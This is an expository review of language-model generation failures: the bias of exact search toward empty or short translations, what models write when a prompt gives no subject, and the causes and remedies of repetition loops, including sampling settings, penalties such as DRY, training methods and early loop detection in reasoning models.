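A top-ranked empty translation is also useless as a sign that information is missing. All of these sentences could be translated, so if an empty translation counted as a rejection, exact search would have a false rejection rate of 51.8%. The problem was worst for long sentences, which contain more information but need more words to translate, and the empty translation almost always ranked first for those above 40 tokens. When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out translations shorter than a quarter of the source, exact search often chose ones only 30% to 50% as long as the source, so the underlying bias is towards short text. A larger and better model still ranked the empty translation first for 25.8% of sentences.

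A common correction for the bias toward short text divides the logarithm of a text's probability by its length. In a test on about half of the sentences, this brought exact search's translations to roughly the right length, but their BLEU score was still slightly below that of ordinary beam search (36.4 against 37.0). The correction removes the advantage of empty translations but does not improve the model's estimate of how well a translation matches its source.

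### Thirty-six prompts about nothing in particular

Most chat models continue a prompt and have no separate source input. Kwon and Zou wrote 36 short prompts in six styles to see what these models write when the prompt gives them no subject. Some prompts were just punctuation, some were single words such as "Actually," and others were sentences such as "Let's think step by step." or "I want to learn about something." They collected 16,000 outputs, each up to 4,096 tokens long, from each of 16 models in four families, at temperature 1.

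They also left out the *chat template*, the markers that normally separate the user's message from a chat model's reply. Without it, the models simply continued the text.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of outputs and mathematics in 24.6%. Meta's Llama models were more literary, writing about literature in 9.1% of outputs, psychology in 7.6% and philosophy in 6.7%. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions. DeepSeek wrote about religion more than the others, though in only 4.6% of outputs, compared with 2.6% for Qwen and under 0.05% for GPT-OSS.

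GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models under study, assigned these labels. That could have biased the results, so the researchers had models from Google and Anthropic relabel a sample. The three models' labels matched completely on only 63% of outputs, but all three classified more than half of GPT-OSS's outputs as programming or mathematics.

The prompts carried some information. Openings such as "This study analyzes" led to more medicine and biology, while conversational words, punctuation and "Let's think step by step." led to more mathematics and programming. A phrase can suggest a research paper or a worked solution without naming a subject. The differences between model families are more convincing, because every family received the same prompts. Those differences also held up when the researchers split the prompts into two halves and compared the results.

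The models sometimes got stuck repeating a phrase. Kwon and Zou counted an output as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repeated stretch made up at least 5% of the text. By this standard, 6.8% of all outputs were degenerate, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. More than 96% of the loops continued until the token limit. They usually began late, after an average of about 3,000 characters for DeepSeek and almost 7,000 for GPT-OSS. By then, the model was conditioning almost entirely on its own output.

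The text the models repeated resembles Whisper's "thanks for watching". Stock phrases from customer service, such as "let me know" and "feel free to", appeared in about 27% of the degenerate outputs from both Qwen and GPT-OSS. One GPT-OSS output consisted of repeated thanks to an absent user and wishes for a fantastic day. Many of GPT-OSS's other loops contained only formatting marks.

### How close unprompted text is to the training data

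If a model with no subject falls back on its prior, its text should resemble its training data more than usual. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, using SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models whose training data are public. For each piece of generated text, they searched the whole training collection for the passage closest in meaning. They then divided the similarity score by the typical score for human writing that was not in the collection:

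calibrated similarity = similarity of the model's text ÷ median similarity of human text

A score of 1 means the model's text is as close to the training data as new human writing is. SmolLM scored about 1 when it continued 1,000 tokens of a Reddit page or research paper, and SmolLM2 scored slightly higher. Both scored higher when they had no document to continue. The effect was strongest in short pieces of text and mostly weakened as the researchers compared longer ones. This would happen if the models reused familiar statements but combined them in new ways.

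A high score does not prove copying, because the method also counts paraphrases. Some of the difference may come from the choice of subject. A model given a document tends to write about that document's topic, which may be rare in the training data, while a model without one tends to choose common topics, for which a close match is easier to find. The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. The instruction-trained versions also received a request such as "Generate a text", which is close to no prompt but does set a task.

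*Magpie* (Xu et al., 2024) used this kind of output as training data. A chat template puts a marker before the user's message, and the researchers gave Llama 3 only the text up to and including that marker. The model had learned to follow that marker with a request, so it wrote one. The researchers then added the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and the model answered its own request. Repeating this produced about 4 million requests with answers, of which the researchers selected 300,000 for training. On some tests, a base version of Llama 3 trained on this selection performed about as well as Meta's own chat version.

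Magpie gives the model no subject, but the marker is informative. It narrows the likely output from text in general to text that users send to assistants, much as a question about a missing chest scan narrows the possible answers. The requests vary because the researchers sampled repeatedly, whereas greedy decoding would have produced the same request every time.

### What such text is evidence of

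Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen's exam questions reflect extensive training on exams. That is plausible, but later training and the sampling settings also shape what a model writes, so unprompted text is not a straightforward sample of the training data. Readers also can't tell from the text alone whether a passage is remembered or invented. One DeepSeek output contained a mathematics problem and a solution labelled as coming from "gpt", and the researchers could not tell whether the model had memorised a real training example or made up a convincing one. Most of the web addresses and social media accounts in the looping outputs were invalid or invented, but one Llama output contained links to real personal accounts on Facebook and Instagram.

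The subjects a model writes about most often are also a poor guide to its abilities. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its outputs, but Kwon and Zou note that it is not necessarily worse than the other models on legal tests. The outputs are more useful for identifying which model wrote them. From a single output, a simple classifier identified the model family 80.4% of the time and the exact model 49.6% of the time. Random guessing among the 16 models would identify the exact model about 6% of the time.

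Whether any of this text is an error depends on what someone asked for. The Google Translate user asked for a translation, so leaving "dog" unchanged would have been better than producing a prophecy. Continuing "Actually," with a short story is not a comparable mistake, because the input called only for a plausible continuation. Magpie's invented requests are the intended output. A continuation of "The findings demonstrate" is harder to judge. It is acceptable as writing, but it describes findings that do not exist and would mislead anyone who took it for a report of real research.

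The chat template changes the task and therefore the output. When Kwon and Zou put "Let's think step by step." inside the usual template, the models often produced a question about what the user would like to think through instead of an essay or proof.

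## Repetition loops in generated text

In a *repetition loop*, a model keeps repeating the same token, phrase or sentence without moving on. Kwon and Zou saw loops after near-empty prompts, but they can also follow detailed prompts. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-2 Large the start of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, the model credited the discovery to the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, then repeated the university's name again and again.

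The researchers also had the model continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, producing 5,000 texts. They counted a text as looping if it ended in a phrase that occurred at least three times in a row. The table also gives the perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability of a typical token, so it is low when the model gives the text a high probability.

| Source of the text | Texts ending in a loop | Perplexity |
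|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.22% | 22.73 |

A typical token has a probability of 1/1.50, or 0.67, in the greedy texts and only 0.08 in the human ones. The model therefore assigns a loop a far higher probability than what people write. Each new token in an established loop has a probability close to 1, so another hundred tokens barely lower the text's total probability, while each informative word in a new sentence lowers it more. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, which keeps human text away from the most predictable wording.

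Beam search looped less than greedy decoding, and adding more candidates reduced looping further, but mainly because the texts were shorter. With 64 or more candidates, GPT-2 stopped immediately after the unicorn prompt, much as translation models tend to produce an empty translation under exact search.

Loops are now less common in ordinary prose. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) used the developers' recommended sampling settings and found loops in none of the prose texts from Qwen3-4B and 7% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. But when they asked for structured output, such as tables, lists and records in JSON format, the rates were 21% for Qwen and 16% for Llama.

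### How each repeat makes the next more likely

A language model gives "oranges" a higher probability after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), using a model they had trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave it 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words, each repeated up to a hundred times in a row. After one earlier copy, more than 90% of tokens became more probable. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off.

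With repetition, the probability of real sentences rose faster and higher than that of random strings, because real sentences were more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding is especially prone to loops for this reason, since it writes sentences that have a high probability from the start. Human writers almost never repeat a sentence immediately, and such repeats make up about 0.02% of the Wikipedia text, so the model's loops were not simply copied from human writing.

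The effect persists in newer models. As an illustration, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, fed a model one sentence, "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place", over and over. The probability of each word quickly approached 1. Chen and Wang tested eleven models from five families on 322 passages, repeating each up to 200 times. They used log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which make it easier to distinguish probabilities close to 1. After 200 copies, the log-odds of a typical token ranged from 6 to 18, depending on the model, or from about 400 to 1 to 66 million to 1 in favour of continuing the loop.

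Speech models behave similarly. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examines models that listen and talk at the same time. Researchers inserted the word "purple" into a conversation that had not contained it, and the more often they inserted it, the more often the model said it during the next twenty seconds.

Some arithmetic shows why a loop can last so long. Suppose that each cycle leads to another with a fixed probability r. The expected number of cycles, including the first, is

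1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

This gives 10 cycles for r = 0.9 and 100 for r = 0.99. Here, r is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the cycle. A ten-token sentence has r ≈ 0.90 if each token has a probability of 0.99, and r ≈ 0.99 if each has a probability of 0.999. This small increase in each token's probability therefore makes the loop about ten times longer.

A fixed r also leaves out self-reinforcement. Suppose instead that the chance of leaving is 10% after the first cycle and halves after each further one. The probability of never leaving is then

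0.90 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81

In practice, the probabilities level off, so the model would probably leave the loop if it could write for long enough. It usually reaches its length limit first.

Lee and colleagues found where each loop began, replaced its first two tokens with other highly probable ones, and let the model continue. The share of looping texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding, and from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling. So many of these loops depended on a choice between tokens of nearly equal probability, although they were very hard to leave once they had begun.

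### Where the tendency comes from

One explanation is that models learn to repeat from repetitive training data. The best evidence is a 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues, described in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026). Li and colleagues sorted training text by how repetitive it was and trained versions of GPT-2 on the different portions. More repetitive training text led to more repetitive output. Blocking attention to repeated words during training reduced the problem, which supports a causal link, at least for models of this type.

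It may seem odd that repetition could be so influential when repeated sentences are so rare in human text. But a model in a loop does not need to know how common loops are in general. It needs to predict what follows several repeats. Suppose that one training text in 1,000 is an endless loop, and that any other text repeats itself at a given point with a probability of 0.1. After n repeats, the probability that the text is an endless loop is

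0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1ⁿ)

This probability is 50% after three repeats and 99% after five. A model that continues the loop at that point is correctly predicting its training data. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports such an effect in a small artificial task. When 0.1% of the training examples were loops, the model's probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

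Another explanation, from Fu and colleagues (2021), is that loops arise from the statistics of language itself. They argued that loops form around *high-inflow* words, which are likely to follow many different words, so text that leaves such a word is likely to return to it soon. Their analysis treats each word as dependent only on the one before. Xu and colleagues object that this cannot explain self-reinforcement, because a model that predicts from the last word alone cannot take into account how often a sentence has already occurred.

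A third account attributes the loops to how the network copies text. An *induction head* is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. At the second "love" in the example about oranges, such a head finds the first "love" and raises the probability of "oranges". Each further copy of the sentence gives the head another match. Chen and Wang note that researchers usually attribute the rise in probability to these heads. Copying is also useful, since a model needs it to reproduce an unusual name from earlier in a document. This account is compatible with the one based on training data. According to Vera Zúñiga, the frequency of repeated word pairs in training text affects whether induction heads form.

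Some researchers look for *repetition neurons*, single units whose activity promotes repetition. A unit that becomes active during loops may only respond to them, so researchers need to change its activity and see whether the loops stop. In *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a pattern of activity rather than a single neuron. Their diffusion models start from random noise and refine a whole text over many steps, feeding each step's prediction into the next. The researchers found the direction in which these predictions differed between repetitive and varied texts, and subtracted it at every step. The share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 7.28% to 4.48%, while the grammar score hardly changed. This direction therefore contributes to the repetition,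 but more than half of the repetition remains after it is removed. The result also may not apply to models that write one token after another.

### What a census of seventeen models can decide

Vera Zúñiga compared these explanations across 17 existing models. Each model received two random tokens and produced its most probable next token, then kept generating with only the latest two tokens as input. Zúñiga repeated this from 96 random starts and recorded how often a model settled on a single token that it would then repeat forever. A model counted as a *funnel* if at least 30% of the starts ended this way and at least 30% reached the same final token. Eight of the 17 models met both conditions.

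Two families of models, Pythia and GPT-Neo, were both trained on a public text collection called the Pile. All four Pythia models were funnels, settling on one token for 37% to 80% of the starts. The three GPT-Neo models did so for only 0% to 5% of the starts, and none was a funnel. Size does not explain the difference, which also appears between models of nearly equal size. Most of the models in both families tended toward the same token, a line break, but Pythia models then wrote line breaks forever, whereas GPT-Neo models went on to write other tokens. The training text alone therefore does not determine whether a model becomes a funnel, at least on this measure.

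The census also counts against the high-inflow explanation. The final tokens had high inflow in 12 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison, but common words tend to have high inflow anyway. Compared with tokens of similar frequency, the final token had unusually high inflow in only one model.

The two families differ in their training details as well as their architecture, and the census doesn't show which difference matters. A Pythia model trained on a version of the Pile with most duplicates removed was still a funnel, but it went through that smaller collection about one and a half times, so it still saw repeated text.

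A two-token window is also too short for the sentence loops that cause trouble in practice. In four of six models, the settling disappeared once the window grew to 16 tokens. Vera Zúñiga therefore does not treat the census as a refutation of Li's experiment, which changed the training data directly. The two results are compatible if repetitive data teach models to repeat and other aspects of a model determine how strongly it does so.

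### Sampling can prevent a loop but also lock one in

Random sampling makes loops much rarer, because the model does not always choose the most probable token. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it lowered the share of repeated four-token sequences from 44.2% to 1.4%, close to the 1.1% in human text. But unrestricted sampling can also derail a text, because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together come up fairly often. One GPT-2 continuation about stranded whales referred to a migration of "umidauda", apparently a made-up species of bird.

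Holtzman and colleagues proposed *nucleus sampling*, also called top-p, which samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value p. With p = 0.95, only 0.36% of the generated texts ended in a loop, and their perplexity of 13.13 was close to that of human text.

This truncation can have the opposite effect once a loop has begun. If p is 0.9 and the next token of the loop has a probability of at least 0.9, top-p sampling removes every alternative. Chen and Wang call such a loop *locked*. Lowering the temperature locks loops sooner because it raises high probabilities further. At a temperature of 0.7, a probability of 0.823 becomes 0.9. In their test with up to 200 copies, top-p sampling at 0.9 kept 71% to 100% of the passages locked through the last ten copies, depending on the model, while unrestricted sampling locked none.

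Even when a model can leave a repetition loop, the probability of doing so may be too low to matter. With their usual settings, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B looped to the length limit in 59 and 54 of 360 structured texts. Sampling without truncation at the same temperature of 0.6 reduced these counts only to 53 and 40. Raising the temperature to 1 as well reduced them to 24 and 0. However, the Llama model then produced only 47% of the items that the prompts requested, down from 66%.

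### Why a fixed penalty can fail

Many programs discourage repetition by lowering the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. A *presence penalty* subtracts the same amount from every token that has already occurred. A *frequency penalty* subtracts more each time a token occurs. The widely used *repetition penalty* instead divides or multiplies the score by a constant.

Suppose that the next token of a loop is ahead of all alternatives combined by 8 in log-odds, which is within the range that Chen and Wang measured. A penalty of 2 applies to this token and to none of the alternatives. The remaining gap favours the loop by

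e^(8 − 2) = e^6 ≈ 400 to 1

After the penalty, the token still has a probability of 0.998, so top-p sampling at 0.9 discards every other token, as it did before. With unrestricted sampling, the penalty would reduce the expected length of a cycle of ten such tokens from about 300 repeats to about 41.

A penalty can guarantee an end to a loop only if it keeps growing until it exceeds the scoring advantage the model gives the repeated tokens. A frequency penalty over the whole text does this, and it left no passage locked in a loop at the end of Chen and Wang's test. But some programs count only the last 64 tokens, which caps the penalty. In ten of the eleven models, the capped penalty left 56% to 99% of passages locked, and a presence penalty of 1 left 77% to 100% locked. The remaining model, Gemma 2 2B, gave its loops a smaller advantage, and each of these two penalties freed most of its passages.

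Penalties on single tokens are also indiscriminate. They make a line break or a speaker's name less likely merely because it has appeared before. *DRY*, short for "don't repeat yourself", instead penalises a token only if it would extend a sequence that already occurs in the text. With the usual settings, a match of n tokens, for n of at least 2, leads to a penalty of

0.8 × 1.75^(n − 2)

The DRY penalty is 0.8 for a match of two tokens, 4.3 for five and 23 for eight. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), Weidmann, Roush and colleagues tested DRY, which Weidmann invented, on three models. It reduced the share of tokens that extended an earlier sequence of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%, while a standard repetition penalty reduced it to 8.3%. A control that altered the scores equally often, but without looking for repeated sequences, had almost no effect (12.1%), so DRY works because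 it matches repeated sequences.

However, DRY stops matching at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks to protect formatting. If a loop consists of short lines or data fields, matches therefore stay short and the penalty stays small. If the longest stretch between such marks has g tokens, the largest possible penalty is 0.8 × 1.75^(g − 3). In the example with a gap of 8, a stretch of six tokens allows a penalty of 4.3, which leaves the loop favored by about 40 to 1. A stretch of eight allows a penalty of 13.1, which makes the odds about 170 to 1 against the loop.

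Chen and Wang confirmed this by inserting colons at regular intervals into sentences that would otherwise lock. Under DRY, 61% of the sentences stayed locked with a colon after every six tokens, but only 0.2% did with a colon after every eight. None stayed locked with semicolons, which do not stop DRY's matching. When the models wrote freely, all 199 loops that persisted under DRY had stretches of seven tokens or fewer.

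The researchers then added a term that grows with the number of times the same continuation has already occurred, regardless of punctuation. In 1,800 structured texts from five models, this cut the number of loops from 167 to 34. None of the 34 reached the length limit, while 150 loops did under DRY alone.

### Text that ought to repeat

The crudest defence against repetition loops forbids any sequence of a given length from appearing twice. This also blocks text that has to recur word for word, such as song refrains, table headings, legal names and mathematical expressions. When Weidmann and colleagues tested it on a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on school mathematics and on general knowledge.

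The same tests showed no measurable loss from DRY, but Chen and Wang found that it lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations constantly reuse expressions. They tested smaller models, which may explain the disagreement, and both teams were promoting methods of their own. Chen and Wang's counting term alone, without DRY's penalty on long matches, restored the accuracy and still prevented nearly all endless loops.

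The harm is clearest when a user asks for repetition. With DRY, the models completed about 10% of such requests, down from over 90%. In a stricter copying test with 160 attempts per model, two models succeeded 126 and 120 times with their normal settings, 29 and 17 times with DRY, and 76 and 62 times with the counting term alone. Weidmann and colleagues report that DRY roughly halved repetition on prompts that require it, and they consider this reduction moderate. But their measure counts both wanted and unwanted repetition, so DRY may have removed some of the repetition the prompts required.

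Making DRY ignore punctuation removes the loops but roughly halves the share of JSON records that a program can read.

### Training models not to loop

Penalties apply to every text, whereas training could in principle teach a model which repetition is useful. *Unlikelihood training* increases the training loss whenever the model gives a high probability to a token that has already appeared. DITTO, a method by Xu and colleagues, trains the model on artificial texts that repeat one sentence many times, and teaches it to halve the sentence's token probabilities with each repeat. The table compares these methods under greedy decoding. Perplexity is measured on human text, so lower values mean better predictions.

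| Training | Repeated four-token sequences | Repeated sentences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.7 |
| Unlikelihood, single tokens | 28.3% | 7.4% | 27.0 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens and sequences | 7.6% | 0.05% | 26.0 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.9% | 24.3 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – |

The stronger form of unlikelihood training left the least repetition, but its texts often had little to do with the prompt, which is harder to notice than repetition. DITTO was also the only method that reversed self-reinforcement. When the other models were given repeated sentences, the probability of repeating them still rose. But DITTO had an advantage in this test because it trains models on exactly this kind of text.

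*Contrastive training* shows the model a good and a bad continuation of the same text. Lee and colleagues used it to repair models they had pruned, which means removing parts of a network so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Pruning had raised the share of looping texts from 5.9% to between 12% and 15%. For each loop, they had the original, unpruned model continue the text from just before the loop began. They then trained the pruned model until the clean continuation was more probable than the loop by a set margin.

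In the main test, this lowered the share of looping texts from 7.3% to 2.2%, while DITTO and unlikelihood training each left more than 5% looping. Combining it with a modified way of learning from the original model lowered the share to 0.6%. Fewer loops did not always mean better writing. When the modified learning method was used alone, an AI judge preferred its output exactly as often as the standard method's (40.1% each).

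Loops are a particular problem in models that transcribe scanned documents. A looping model never writes the end token, so it occupies memory and computing time until it reaches the length limit, and other requests have to wait. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found that one such request can nearly double the cost of processing a whole group of requests. They trained their models on pairs of transcripts in which the rejected one was a loop, and this reduced loops by up to 87.6%. Their two finished models still looped on 0.40% and 0.20% of test pages.

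Training on clean examples alone may be enough to stop loops in some cases. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a modified Qwen model that sometimes repeated itself during long tasks in Chinese. Training on 200 clean long examples lowered the rate on one task from 20% to 0%, while training on 169 or 218 pairs of good and bad outputs did not help. These rates seem to come from about ten attempts each. A model that still looped 20% of the time would have about an 11% chance of completing ten attempts without a loop, so the improvement could be luck. The pairs may have failed because there were too few of them, since Lee and colleagues needed about 4,000 for the full benefit.

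### Is a loop a response to missing information?

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) argues that repetition and invented facts are both fallbacks for a model that is uncertain how to continue. The researchers gave models the start of a numbered list, such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", although the rings have only five. The models typically listed correct items first, then false ones, and finally repeated earlier items.

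Small models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones invented more items. From smaller to larger models in the Pythia family, the average number of repeated items per list fell from 16.4 to 9.7, while the number of false ones rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Raising the temperature also reduced repetition but increased invention. Asking for 25 items pushes a model towards one fault or the other, but the pattern remained when the researchers didn't specify a number. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

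Several findings fit this account less well. Models sometimes loop when transcribing a scanned page, even though the page contains all the information they need. Holtzman and colleagues got loops in 74% of texts with greedy decoding and 0.2% with unrestricted sampling. They used the same model and the same kind of prompts for both, so a lack of information cannot explain the difference. A looping model also doesn't look uncertain, because it gives its next token a probability close to 1. Ivgi and colleagues reply that uncertainty may disappear from the probabilities once the model has settled on a fallback. That is possible, but it makes their explanation harder to test.

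Missing information alone does not seem to be enough to cause loops. The diffusion models that Zhang and colleagues studied come close to a direct test of this, because they generated text without any prompt. Repetition increased with the strength of the feedback from the model's own earlier predictions, and a model trained without this feedback produced almost no repetition.

The evidence suggests that loops start and continue for different reasons. A lack of information can make a loop more likely to start, because a model without new information to use may repeat what it has already written. Greedy decoding or a repetitive format can also start one. Self-reinforcement then keeps the loop going, whether or not the prompt was informative. The same distinction could apply to Whisper, where added noise often triggers loops.

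The right remedy depends on why the model is repeating itself. A model that has listed all five colours of the Olympic rings should stop, and one that has run out of facts should indicate this in its output. But a model stuck on a scanned page should continue processing it, because there is more text on the page.

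## Reasoning models that go round in circles

A *reasoning model* writes out a long chain of working before it answers. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* links an earlier decline in loops among ordinary chat models to larger models and better training text. Loops have returned with reasoning models because written reasoning so often goes back to earlier material, to restate the question, recheck a result, or start again after dropping an approach. A model trained on such text learns that going back is a normal next step, and sometimes it never stops. *AgentVQA* (2026) gives an example from GLM-4.1V-Thinking, a model that reasons about images and video. When describing a person who was laying out shapes, the model wrote repeatedly that the person "then places another triangle next to the circle and the triangle".

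### Loop rates on competition mathematics

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school math contest. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens per answer. An answer counted as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive words or tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. The table gives the looping rates at temperature 0. The numbers in the model names are sizes in billions of parameters.

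| Model | Looping answers |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Greedy decoding gives nearly the same answer every time, so each rate is based on about 60 separate cases and small differences mean little. But the larger models in a family clearly looped less. Most models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the 20 hardest problems and 13% to the 20 easiest. The chat versions of some of these models barely looped, although some of those versions had much lower token limits.

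The measured rate of looping depends heavily on how a loop is defined. When the researchers counted any 10-gram that appeared ten times, QwQ-32B's rate rose from 4% to 49%. They read answers that only this looser rule had flagged, and in nearly all of them the repetition was harmless, such as a calculation that kept using the same expression.

The OpenThinker3 models were trained on reasoning that QwQ-32B generated. A model that had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities exactly would loop as often as QwQ-32B does. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 30% of its answers and QwQ-32B in 4%, so most of the smaller model's loops must result from its failure to learn those probabilities exactly.

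### An easy step back and a hard step forward

Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the correct next step with a probability of 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with a probability of 0.3. The correct step depends on the problem, and the student cannot tell which of five candidates it is. Restating a fact is easy to learn. The student gets the lowest training penalty by spreading the 0.7 evenly over the candidates:

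P(restating) = 0.3

P(each candidate step) = 0.7 / 5 = 0.14

With greedy decoding, the student always restates the fact, although the teacher usually moved on. The student is then in the same position as before, so it restates the fact again. Greedy decoding had the same effect in the example of the hundred silent clips.

The researchers tested this on a small model trained to walk through a network of points. Five branches led from a junction, and only one reached the goal. The training walks returned to the start 30% of the time. With greedy decoding, the model kept walking from the start to the junction and back. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for choosing a branch at random. Shortening the branches made the correct one easier to learn, and the loops almost disappeared.

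Loops also appeared when there was nothing hard to learn. In another version, the branches in the training walks were picked at random from the five available, so the model should have given each a probability of 0.2. It slightly favoured some branches, and tended to favour the same ones on its next visit to the junction. Greedy decoding therefore kept entering the same wrong branches and reached the goal in only 44% of cases. Self-reinforcement alone cannot explain this, because the model's second choice also stayed the same in 60% of pairs of consecutive visits, although greedy decoding never took it. Training on walks that favoured untried branches removed the loops.

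Real reasoning is much harder to sort into steps, but one of the team's examples fits the first account. The problem was to pair up twelve letters and find a probability. OpenThinker3-1.5B, the student model, counted the pairings correctly, then kept restating that each pair was in alphabetical order. The researchers sampled 50 continuations each from the student and its teacher, starting where the final loop began. GPT-5 judged that 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's contained a useful insight. In another problem, the teacher also got stuck when it continued from a point where the student had already been repeating itself, so a repetitive context can apparently cause looping even in a model that would otherwise have avoided it.

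### What a higher temperature repairs

All nine models looped less at higher temperatures. But the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer answers than their teacher, and the example of the proof shows why. Applying different temperatures to the student's probabilities gives:

| Temperature | Restating the fact | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
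| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The teacher assigns the correct step a probability of 0.70. No temperature can raise the student's probability for that step above 1/6, the value it would approach if all six options became equally likely. A higher temperature gets the student out of the loop but doesn't make it favor the correct step, so it wanders.

The network experiments show the same limit. In a version where the training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, the model reached the goal 72% of the time at temperature 1, and its walks were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. In the version with equally likely branches, where the model's errors were small, temperature 1 brought the success rate to about 99% and the walks to their proper length.

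Randomness can also lower a model's test scores. In July 2026, Liquid AI, a company that makes small language models, described a way to train loops out of them in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*. Before this training, the company's own model scored better on tests as the temperature rose. Afterwards, both models in the study did best at low temperatures and got worse near 1. Some of the usual benefit of a high temperature for reasoning models may therefore come from escaping loops rather than from exploring ideas better.

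### Loops of meaning

A model can repeat the same reasoning without repeating a sentence. For example, it writes "Wait, maybe I misread the problem", tries the same approach in other words, fails, and starts again. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of repetition in the model's activations. They averaged the activations for each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 groups by similarity. In the looping texts they present, the model began to cycle through the same groups well before it repeated any wording.

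*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports that in a substantial share of failed attempts at AIME problems, the model kept restarting from steps it had already found to be wrong. Larger models did this less.

Just before the wording began to repeat, words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent, and the model's attention to earlier uses of them rose. Duan and colleagues conclude that this concentration of attention drives the loop. The timing is consistent with that, but a model that is failing to solve a problem would write "wait" often even if the word didn't help cause the loop. Once the wording repeated, the activations for a given word became almost identical from one cycle to the next.

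To measure how common loops are, the team wrote 700 tasks likely to cause them, such as long division to hundreds of digits, Tower of Hanoi puzzles and riddles about liars. At a temperature of 0.6, open reasoning models repeated sentences in 4% to 45% of tasks. Models without reasoning training did so in less than 3%, which supports the idea that models learn to loop from reasoning text.

Loops of digits were common in every kind of model, but the team's count of them is doubtful. It counted any repeating sequence of more than 500 tokens as a loop, reasoning that no task needed more than 500 digits. Yet one of its example tasks is to calculate the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer contains 700 zeros in a row and could count as a loop.

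This also affects an apparent disagreement about model size. Duan and colleagues report no clear link between looping and either model size or distillation. But in their data, sentence loops became less common with size, falling from 45% to 36% between the 7B and 32B versions of R1-Distill-Qwen, and from 10% to 4% between the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3. Digit loops became more common with size in Qwen3, which hides the trend in the totals. The evidence on distillation is more mixed, because one distilled 8B model repeated sentences less often than the ordinary Qwen3-8B (6% against 10%).

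### Raising an alarm before the words repeat

If loops of meaning come first, a program could detect them early. Duan and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell looping from normal reasoning. It gives sentence number i a score xᵢ, and the program keeps a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in normal reasoning. A single suspicious sentence has little lasting effect, but a series of them makes the total climb. The program raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it raised the alarm before the repetition began in 64% to 76% of looping texts, on average 37 to 51 sentences earlier. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal texts.

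That false alarm rate is high for ordinary use. If 100 out of 1,000 Qwen3-8B answers were going to end in a loop, the detector would catch 64 of them and interrupt 270 normal answers, based on its measured detection rate of 64% and false alarm rate of 30%. About four in five alarms would therefore be false.

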